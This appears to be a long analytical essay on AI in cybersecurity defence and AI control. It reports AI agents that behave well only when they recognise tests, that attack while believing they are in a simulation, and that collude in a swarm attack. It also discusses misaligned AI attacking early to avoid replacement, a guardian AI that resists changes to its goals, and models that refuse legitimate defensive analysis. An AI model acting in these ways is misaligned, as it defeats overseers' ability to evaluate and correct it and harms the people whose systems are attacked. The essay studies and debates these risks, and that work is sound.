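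An untrustworthy model that recognizes 95% of tests, and behaves well only when it recognizes one, would pass any single test 95% of the time. A trustworthy model would always pass, so a single pass is almost no evidence that a model is trustworthy. If the untrustworthy model recognized each test independently of the others, it would pass 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time, and a long series of tests would be quite informative. But the tests probably aren't independent, because they tend to resemble each other, and a model that recognizes one may well recognize them all.

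Suspecting a test may also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude seems to have been more willing to attack because it believed everything was a simulation. Test results may therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and developers can't always tell which.

More realistic tests should help, but they may not remove every clue. Researchers at LawZero altered the internal activity of several small and medium-sized language models while the models read one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of alteration, one that developers have used in training and one that they sometimes use in ordinary operation. The researchers discuss the possibility that a model could detect training from such signals alone, whatever text it is reading. But they had to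 ask the models directly, and they did not show that any model uses such signals to decide how to behave.

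## Whether defence can keep up with attack

A defending AI could be entirely trustworthy and still lose. Its chances depend partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort an attack takes compared with stopping it. If a criminal can spend $1,000 on an attack that would cost $1 million to prevent, the balance favours attack, though a defender who can afford the $1 million may still win.

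### Software, bodies and power grids

The balance between attack and defence varies by field, largely because some things are much easier to repair than others. When programmers fix a flaw in a web browser, they can send the fix to a billion computers at almost no cost per copy. The closest equivalent for the human body is a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to their approval, and health workers then had to inject people one at a time.

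Power grids fall in between. Engineers can update the software that controls a grid, but they may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that owners of industrial systems can't patch within three days and should concentrate on making fewer systems reachable from the internet. If an attack damages equipment, recovery is slower still. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article contributed by Siemens Energy, contrasts the 15 minutes AI may need to exploit a flaw with the months a utility may need to recover. Siemens Energy and Ampyx both sell services to utilities, but a recovery time of months is plausible, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

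Some software is hard to repair. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports on flaws in internet-connected devices. Many cheap devices never receive updates, so finding their flaws helps attackers more than it helps their owners.

### A patching race

A simple model shows how speed affects the balance. Suppose a company releases a fix on day 0, and the share of systems without it halves every h days. The share still exposed on day t is

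2^(−t/h)

If the share of exposed systems halves every 10 days (h = 10 days), 87% are still exposed to an attack on day 2, but only 12.5% to one on day 30.

AI can shorten t, the time between the release of a fix and the attack. Once a fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. An open-weight model has already turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. If AI brings the attack forward from day 30 to day 2, seven times as many systems are still exposed.

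Defenders can use AI to reduce h, for example by testing whether a fix will break anything else. The table gives the share of systems still exposed for different values of h.

| Time for the unpatched share to halve | Attack on day 2 | Attack on day 10 | Attack on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 87% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 days | 76% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 1 day | 25% | 0.1% | Almost none |

Patching twice as fast helps little against an attack on day 2. To get exposure back down to 12.5%, defenders would have to halve the unpatched share every 16 hours. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organizations to patch within hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

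The model leaves out systems that nobody patches. If these make up 10% of the total, exposure on day 30 is about 21% instead of 12.5%, and it never falls below 10%. The model also assumes that a fix exists when the race begins. If attackers find a flaw first, every system is exposed until somebody notices. Defenders can prevent any exposure by finding the flaw before the software goes on sale, and this is where AI could help them most.

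Defenders who don't yet have a fix can also reduce exposure by restricting access. If news of a critical flaw in website software leaks early, an encyclopaedia can close its site for a few hours with little harm, but an emergency service can't.

### Whether a defender needs the attacker's abilities

The online essay *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* discusses defence against misaligned AI that threatens humanity's existence. It argues that a defending AI would need broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against if it is to protect people indefinitely without itself damaging humanity's future. It might need those capabilities at a higher or lower level, and it might need extra ones, just as police officers have to track suspects as well as handle guns.

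The thesis rests on three claims about conflict:

- Both sides need the same knowledge. Hackers and security engineers both have to understand programming, operating systems and networks.
- Both sides have to search for weaknesses. A defender can't wait to learn about them from attacks if a single attack could be fatal.
- Unequal conflicts contain equal ones. An army and a guerrilla force have different strategies, but soldiers on both sides have to shoot well in a firefight.

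If the thesis is right, a weak AI can't defend against a strong one, so people can't avoid the problem of trusting a powerful defender.

The essay gives a good reason why the thesis may be too strong. An attacker has to find only one flaw, while a defender has to make sure there are none, but the defender can rule out whole categories of flaws without finding each one. If 700 of a program's 1,000 flaws come from mistakes in handling memory, rewriting the program in a language that prevents such mistakes removes all 700. That work takes different skills from hacking, and disconnecting a computer from the internet takes hardly any skill.

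The defender may also face a weaker opponent than the thesis assumes. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that a misaligned AI might attack while it is no stronger than humanity, because its developers would otherwise soon replace it. Even an attack that would probably fail could serve its goals better than certain deletion. An early, failed attack would warn people, though they would still have to prepare for stronger systems.

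The symmetry thesis is therefore most convincing when the defender has to respond to an intelligent opponent's every move, and less convincing when precautions work against many kinds of attack.

### Byrnes's case that good AI could fail

Safe AI may fail to stop dangerous AI even if the two are equally capable. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. He gives four main reasons: attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them act, good AGIs may lack resources, and defenders may have to prevent bad AGIs from being created.

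The premise about attack and defence is strong for biology and weaker for software, for the reasons above. It matters most if one successful attack could end civilization. If each attack does limited harm, a defence that fails occasionally is still worth having.

The premise about trust already has some support from ordinary cybersecurity. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cites a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. A hospital that lets an agent change its servers has to worry about crashes, which don't matter to an attacker. A defender may also have no legal right to repair other people's computers. However, many useful jobs need little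 trust, such as looking for flaws in unreleased code, where an AI can't shut anything down.

The premise about resources is less persuasive, at least early on. Companies and governments own nearly all of the world's computers, and an escaped AI would have to steal or rent what it needed. Any shortage for defenders would come from people devoting too little of that computing power to defence. Defenders also have to divide their effort among all possible targets, while an attacker can concentrate on one.

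Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem of bad AGIs. The options he considers feasible are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on a friendly AGI that they could no longer correct or switch off, or build a massive defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these. Relying on a friendly AGI would also bring back the problem of trust in its most severe form, because nobody could fix a mistake in its motives.

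Byrnes's argument seriously challenges the idea that good AI will automatically cancel out bad AI. But it concerns AGIs powerful enough to threaten the whole world. Experiments with today's agents can test his claims about trust and attacks on computers, but not his claim that defence would fail against such AGIs.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed that people shift the balance towards defence by speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself, not just technology in general. In *My techno-optimism*, an essay from November 2023, he called this approach "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential.

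Buterin gives examples of defences from several fields. Better ventilation and air filters can reduce the spread of a virus that nobody has identified yet, which a vaccine can't do. More secure software protects people's computers, and tools that let readers add context to misleading posts help protect public debate. He also wants these defences to be decentralized, because he worries that a single powerful protector could become a tyrant.

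The main difficulty is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws for a software company can find the same flaws for a criminal. D/acc works best for things like air filters, which are of little use to an attacker but are slow to install. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if superintelligence might arrive within a few years. One of his suggestions was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

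When a technology helps both attackers and defenders, its developer can still give it to defenders first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this "differential access". The largest example so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic (2026) announced Glasswing on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organizations used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, to look for flaws in their own software. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organizations, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

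Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and by May had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that controlled their own code could fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of a related Anthropic product fixed more than 2,100 flaws using a less capable model.

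VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that only 217 of the 37,966 flaws in Anthropic's public records were labelled "fixed". In the eight weeks to 2 November, Anthropic had added about 215 findings a day but only 15 fixes in total. Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost nothing was getting fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

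Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these numbers and found that VulnCheck had been too harsh. Anthropic also counted fixes that maintainers had published without replying to its reports, which brought the total to 629. Dividing the number of fixes by all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 of them. About 12% of the reported flaws had a fix. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products.

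Even 12% is low. It is slightly below May's 14%, though the two figures are not quite comparable because May's covers only serious flaws. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that maintainers had not had much time. That explanation was weaker by November, although many of the reports were new.

Checking whether possible flaws are real takes much of the effort. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October but had been able to review only about 6,000. Its new service sends unchecked reports to projects that agree to receive them, which removes Anthropic's bottleneck by passing the checking to maintainers. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not consider them security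 flaws.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks every finding and provides evidence for it before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 software projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of those flaws. They may have been easier to fix, but the difference in fix rates suggests that a defender's AI can help more by producing fewer, better reports.

VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

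Defenders waste a head start if they patch slowly. If they get a model 180 days before attackers do, a fix released on the first day will reach almost every system by the time attackers catch up, but one released on day 178 will leave 87% of systems exposed. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

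### Epoch AI's review

The head start matters only if Mythos Preview could do things that attackers' models could not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined this in June by separating discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was clearly ahead in exploit development.

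The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was mixed. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organizations may have found more partly because they searched harder. One company claimed that even small open models could recognize some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

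These findings are somewhat worrying for defenders, because attackers need exploits, while defenders mainly use them to confirm that a flaw is real. But if ordinary models are already good at finding flaws, defenders can start searching without waiting for special access. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index explicitly measures defence, so the index provides little evidence about whether defenders are gaining as quickly as attackers.

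### Breaking into a network nobody was guarding

The clearest evidence of progress in attack came in December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the best result had been breaking into a small, weakly defended network. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

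Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. Thesis9 also notes that OpenAI's safeguards were off, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching.

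The missing security team matters a great deal. An attacker may get in through a single flaw, but usually has to take many more steps to reach anything valuable, and defenders may need to notice only one of them. If an attack takes ten steps and a team has an independent 20% chance of noticing each, the team will miss the whole attack only about 11% of the time. The team must then respond in time, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in July.

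Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence about stealth. In tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evasion, up from 51%. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target. The Zero Energy result therefore shows that good security controls alone may no longer keep out the best models, but not that attackers would beat a network with alert defenders or defensive AI.

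### When safeguards stop the defenders

The balance also depends on who can use the best models. After its breach, Hugging Face found that leading American models refused to analyse the attack, so its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have also met high refusal rates as developers try to prevent misuse. In *The safety penalty*, a post for the networking company Cisco, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow the response to real attacks.

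Attackers run into the same safeguards and find the same way around them. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen criminals switch to open-source models after Claude refused to help. Safeguards on closed models can still help the public if those models are much better than the open ones. But they give defenders an advantage only if defenders can get past them and attackers can't.

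Developers are trying to help defenders keep up with attackers. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests. Anthropic lifts some restrictions for security professionals through a verification programme. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another Anthropic programme, which works with 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial systems.

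These programmes are still small. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. A company under attack may also not have time to go through vetting.

Hugging Face's experience shows that an unrestricted model can be very useful in an emergency, even if it is not the best one available. But one company's investigation can't settle whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers overall.

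### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

In September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but despite earlier fears, observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The position was much the same in early November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month.

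On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC emphasized that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

That detail is partly reassuring, because it means familiar precautions still work. But it also means attackers can do more harm without a Mythos-class model, by using AI to reach more of the organizations that have neglected those precautions. Finding thousands of new flaws doesn't help an organization that hasn't fixed the old ones. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

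### Could agents take over the internet?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower AI development in an essay published on 12 September 2026, quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls together.

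Amodei based the prediction on the Hugging Face incident. The evaluation group METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the improvised message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Some agents risked their own scores on the test to run experiments that might help the group. Amodei reasoned that a more capable swarm behaving the same way could do far more damage.

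Several security experts told Sabin they doubted this. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said people can invent endless frightening scenarios if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next.

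Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made the more specific objection that a swarm of AI agents comes with "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its software is simple, while a swarm of agents needs models and a lot of computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can monitor them and cut them off, and if they use an open one, somebody has to pay for the computers.

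The cost of computing may limit attackers less than it seems. If breaking into each network cost only $50, as in the fastest Zero Energy run, breaking into a million networks would cost $50 million. That is too much for most criminals but not for a government, and agents could also steal computing power. However, real networks vary much more than copies of one simulation, and some have people watching them.

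Other experts thought a swarm could do great damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, the security chief at Ivanti, expected that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause serious disruption.

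The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The critics' best arguments are against a takeover of the whole internet, which Amodei did not explain in detail. Their arguments are much weaker against the possibility of damage on the scale he described, since one flaw in a popular product can expose millions of computers that otherwise have little in common.

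## Who would direct a defending AI, and what it may do

Someone has to decide what a defending AI may do and to whom, even if it is trustworthy and capable. Proposals range from software that advises the police to a machine that governs the world. A more powerful defender could stop more kinds of threat, but it could also do more harm if the wrong people directed it.

### Help for existing institutions

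The most modest proposal leaves decisions to existing institutions. AI would find evidence and suggest what to do, and police officers, judges and regulators would decide whether to do it.

Police operations against ordinary malware suggest how this might work. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that US authorities removed a malicious program called Gootloader from more than 100 servers in November. They blamed it for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the US, and also seized domains that criminals had used. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) calls the operation international. A defending AI could trace infected servers in such an operation without having the power to change anything on them.

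The main advantage of having the police or another existing institution direct a defending AI is accountability. If the AI identifies the wrong suspect, a judge can refuse the warrant, and the victim of a mistake can sue. But these institutions are often slow, and their powers usually end at the border. The police also need evidence of a crime before they can do much. An AI that gained influence entirely through legal persuasion might give them no grounds to stop it.

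### Many AIs with different owners

OpenAI's founders hoped in 2015 that many AIs would keep each other in check. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes their founding statement, which calls for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and as widely distributed as safely possible.

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked whether making AI openly available would also empower a Dr. Evil. Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would similarly "stop the occasional bad actors". He was more worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

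Under this proposal, nobody has to trust a single owner, but it works only if the AIs are roughly equal in strength and don't all work together. Slate Star Codex doubted they would be equal. If one AI went from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability in a month, no other AI could keep it in check. The essay also warned that when a careful developer publishes research, a careless one can use it before anybody has tested it properly.

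The AIs might also collude. If several of them wanted something their owners did not, they could all gain by hiding each other's misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the Hugging Face attack even though they were in separate sandboxes, but they all came from one company, so this is only weak evidence that AIs with rival owners would collude. Owners could make collusion harder by restricting communication between AIs, which is a form of containment.

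AIs that stay loyal to different owners might fight instead. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which developers learn to make AIs that follow orders, and more and more people control one that can improve itself. Any of these people could order their AI to hide, become more powerful and attack first. The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so nobody can punish an attacker in a later round. Each owner does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off at peace. The essay predicts that the least ethical owner would strike first, because more ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

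The danger grows with the number of owners. If each had an independent 1% chance of ordering such an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 9% with nine owners and 63% with 100. According to the essay, people have survived a similar standoff over nuclear weapons, but with only nine countries involved. The argument also depends on the assumption that a first strike would probably succeed, so better defences would make one less tempting.

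One reader of the essay pointed out that fighting between AIs could harm people even if the good AIs won. For example, a defender might cut off a city's electricity to isolate an attacker in the grid's control system.

### An early lead in resources

The researcher Carl Shulman has described a more hopeful possibility, in which aligned AI comes first and uses its lead to do research, run factories and security forces, and build up industry with unclaimed resources in space. A misaligned AI built later might match its technology but would have far fewer resources.

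Shulman thinks such a wealthy civilization could find almost any software flaw that a poor attacker could, and produce extremely secure systems. It could stop biological weapons with physical barriers, detectors and sterilization. It could also build so many interceptors that nuclear missiles would deter much less.

The defender could take resources in space rather than raid anyone's laboratory. Shulman argues that taking them would not violate any state's sovereignty because they are unclaimed, although it might violate the Outer Space Treaty unless countries agreed to revise it.

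One critic replied that an aligned AI could not expand like this until people wanted it to. Most people would probably find its growing power frightening and try to limit it, even if the developers assured them it was aligned. An AI might also become capable of taking over the world before it could build much in space.

Shulman answered that such rapid growth could let a country safely disarm its rivals. Governments would therefore have to choose between expanding quickly and making verifiable agreements to hold back, and every option would look frightening. This may be right, but it makes the point about sovereignty less reassuring, because a country that could disarm all the others would threaten their independence even if it had never crossed a border.

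The lead would also have to be long enough to build an industry in space, but the best closed models are currently only months ahead of open-weight ones.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

A more direct approach is to put an AI in charge. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a global guardian that would protect humanity for a limited time, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Goertzel wanted it to be only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. That is still a large gap, since apes have little say in what humans do.

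The Nanny's goals would include reducing disease and scarcity, and preventing technologies that could stop it from doing its job. It would strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel argues from five premises. Halting technological progress is impractical. Progress lets people do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Humans will be less and less able to monitor that progress. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably guide humanity through an explosive rise in machine intelligence. Finally, a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable, so people need temporary protection while they work out what they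 want.

The fourth premise is doubtful. According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, and perhaps all, of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. In reply to similar criticism, Goertzel said that preserving an AI's goals through radical self-improvement is especially hard, and that the Nanny would not have to do this. His point about self-improvement is reasonable, but the Nanny's original goals would still have to be right.

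Those goals could easily go wrong. If a "strong majority" means 70%, the Nanny could do something that 60% of people oppose. An instruction to prevent technologies that might interfere with its work could apply to an off switch. Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the goals perfectly. He wanted the Nanny to listen to people who thought it had misunderstood its goals, but acknowledged that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

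Critics also objected that a Nanny would require a world government. Goertzel largely agreed, saying that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely, or one group would have to install the Nanny without asking everyone else. He compared the Nanny to government in general, which he disliked but considered necessary.

He replied to the worry that the Nanny would become a dictator by saying that power corrupts humans because of their psychology, which an AI need not share. This does not address what the people who choose the Nanny's goals might do. They could also remove the time limit. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later paper by Goertzel, mentions a version that would hold back superintelligence forever.

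### Pivotal acts and Critch's objection

A defender might not need to govern the world if one step could make it safe. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Some examples are peaceful, such as an AI copying the minds of 50 researchers into computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each day would give them about 27 years to work on alignment.

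The controversial kind of pivotal act uses an aligned AI to stop everybody else from building dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's best-known example is burning all GPUs, the processors used to train AI. In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that an AI that can prevent every other dangerous AI must be powerful, so nobody can rely on limited abilities to make it safe.

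In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) says he does not think the first group to build a safe AGI should destroy everyone else's hardware. He does agree that badly designed AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after that group succeeds, one of them will probably cause extinction eventually.

His main objection is that just planning such an act does harm. Other developers who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will hurry to build AGI first. The group will have to recruit people who are willing to attack outsiders, and those people may come to distrust each other. Once the group's members have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, and they might be wrong about whether it is aligned.

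Critch wants developers to show neutral, influential outsiders what their systems can do, which would help win support for regulation. He thinks humanity should have ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

One reader replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Most people who favour pivotal acts do so because they don't expect governments or the UN to act in time, so telling them to leave it to the UN doesn't help much. The disagreement is largely about whether developers can persuade institutions. Critch's point about hostility matters even if they can't, because a plan that speeds up the race leaves less time for everything else.

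In the follow-up essay that quotes Yudkowsky, Critch suggested that many states and companies could achieve a similar result together. They might make the internet much more secure and install devices that disable suspicious computers with electromagnetic pulses. Acting together and gradually would cause less alarm than one company acting alone.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another reader pointed out that the devices would in effect be missiles, and wondered what would happen after a false alarm. If the network checked a billion computers a day and was wrong only once in 100 million checks, it would attack ten harmless computers a day.

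These problems are serious, but sharing control is still better than having one company do the same thing alone. People can also make progress without any single decisive event. *Pivotal acts means something specific* quotes the objection that the term encourages heroic actions, which are not usually how people make complex systems safer.

### Obeying the law against an opponent who need not

The essay that suggested misaligned AIs might attack early, while no stronger than humanity, also explains why the law could put defenders at a disadvantage. An aligned defender does what its owners want, and they will normally tell it to obey the law because courts can punish them. A rogue AI, by contrast, can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people.

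Defenders also have some legal advantages, such as public trust, staff and help from the authorities. If the owner of a rogue AI wants to stop it, a defender may be able to act with the owner's permission. The problem is harder if the owner refuses, perhaps because they don't believe the AI is dangerous. Giving defenders wider powers would help, but people could abuse them.

Suppose a security company's AI finds that a rogue agent has copied itself onto a dentist's computer in Ohio without the dentist's knowledge. May the defending AI enter the computer and delete the agent?

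If the dentist agrees, the company may generally enter the dentist's computer. Otherwise, the main obstacle in the US is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Lawfare describes as the country's primary anti-hacking law. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* explains that, on the prevailing view, private parties may not "hack back" at all. Hacking back usually means that a victim breaks into the attacker's computer. The company would have less excuse for breaking in, because the dentist is not an attacker.

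One reason for the ban is that a counterattack can damage connected systems that had nothing to do with the original attack, or lead the attacker to retaliate. Stener notes in *Delegating Hacking Back* that Congress has twice declined to relax the rules, partly because it is hard to know who is behind an attack.

The FBI has more options if it gets a warrant. In 2021 hackers left hidden programs on many organizations' Microsoft email servers. Hundreds of the servers remained exposed, many probably belonging to small and medium-sized businesses. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code* explains that a warrant allowed the FBI to enter victims' servers and delete the programs without affecting other files.

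The FBI later did something similar with malware called PlugX. The Justice Department says the operation removed it from about 4,258 computers and networks in the US under nine warrants. The department obtained the first warrant in August 2024, and the last expired in January 2025. The FBI first tested the deletion commands to make sure they would not interfere with the computers' legitimate functions. It notified the owners through their internet providers.

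A judge might therefore let the FBI delete the agent from the dentist's computer. A fixed command that people had tested, even if AI wrote it, would be easier to justify than a defending AI that improvises. But a rogue agent may respond to attempts to remove it, so a fixed command might not work.

In August 2026 President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which creates a programme for vetted American companies to spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups online. This newer route would not help the dentist. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) contrasts the programme with the earlier ban. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, sees it as a start on defining how governments and companies can work together to contain AI-powered threats.

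The companies would have to work under close federal control. Two government directors must review every operation and approve it in writing, and they can't approve one likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A company that finds it has unintentionally targeted a computer in the US must stop and report this immediately. The programme covers only foreign groups that commit cybercrime, so it does not seem to cover an escaped agent with no criminals behind it, even on a computer abroad. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* adds that the memorandum leaves out details its success depends on.

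The law is less clear if the defending AI enters the dentist's computer without anyone telling it to. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds that existing law may offer no clear way to hold AI companies responsible for their agents' attacks. A company that deliberately sends in a defender could therefore face a more obvious legal risk than one whose agent breaks in by itself.

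The defender can still legally warn the dentist, block the infected computer from its clients' networks and give evidence to the FBI. The internet provider might also agree to disconnect the computer. But these steps may take too long. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, one agent would become 4,096 in three days, almost as many as the computers and networks in the PlugX operation.

Lawmakers could reduce this delay without allowing every company to hack back. For example, judges could be available at all hours to approve specific, tested removal tools, with a record of every computer the tools enter. This would not cover computers in countries that refuse to cooperate.

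### Misuse by the owner

A defending AI that could stop every rogue AI would first have to find them, which would probably require monitoring almost every computer in the world. It would also need to overpower owners who resisted. Whoever commanded it could use the same abilities to spy on journalists or shut down a political opponent's campaign.

Alignment does not protect against an owner who gives harmful orders. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AGIs will follow their controllers' orders, partly because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. An AI that refused harmful orders would be safer in this respect, but people would have to trust its judgement about which orders to refuse.

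A 2015 Slate Star Codex essay treated misuse of AI as a smaller concern than losing control of it altogether. The essay argued that a government could break up a company that became too powerful, and that even a takeover by Google would be much less bad than human extinction. The comparison with extinction is fair, but breaking up a company does not help if the government commands the defender. Misuse could also last a very long time, because the defender could stop anybody from building an AI to challenge it.

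Dividing control would help. Any major action could require the agreement of five out of seven overseers, just as Guillotine requires for loosening the restrictions on an AI. But that would offer little protection if one president appointed all seven for their loyalty.

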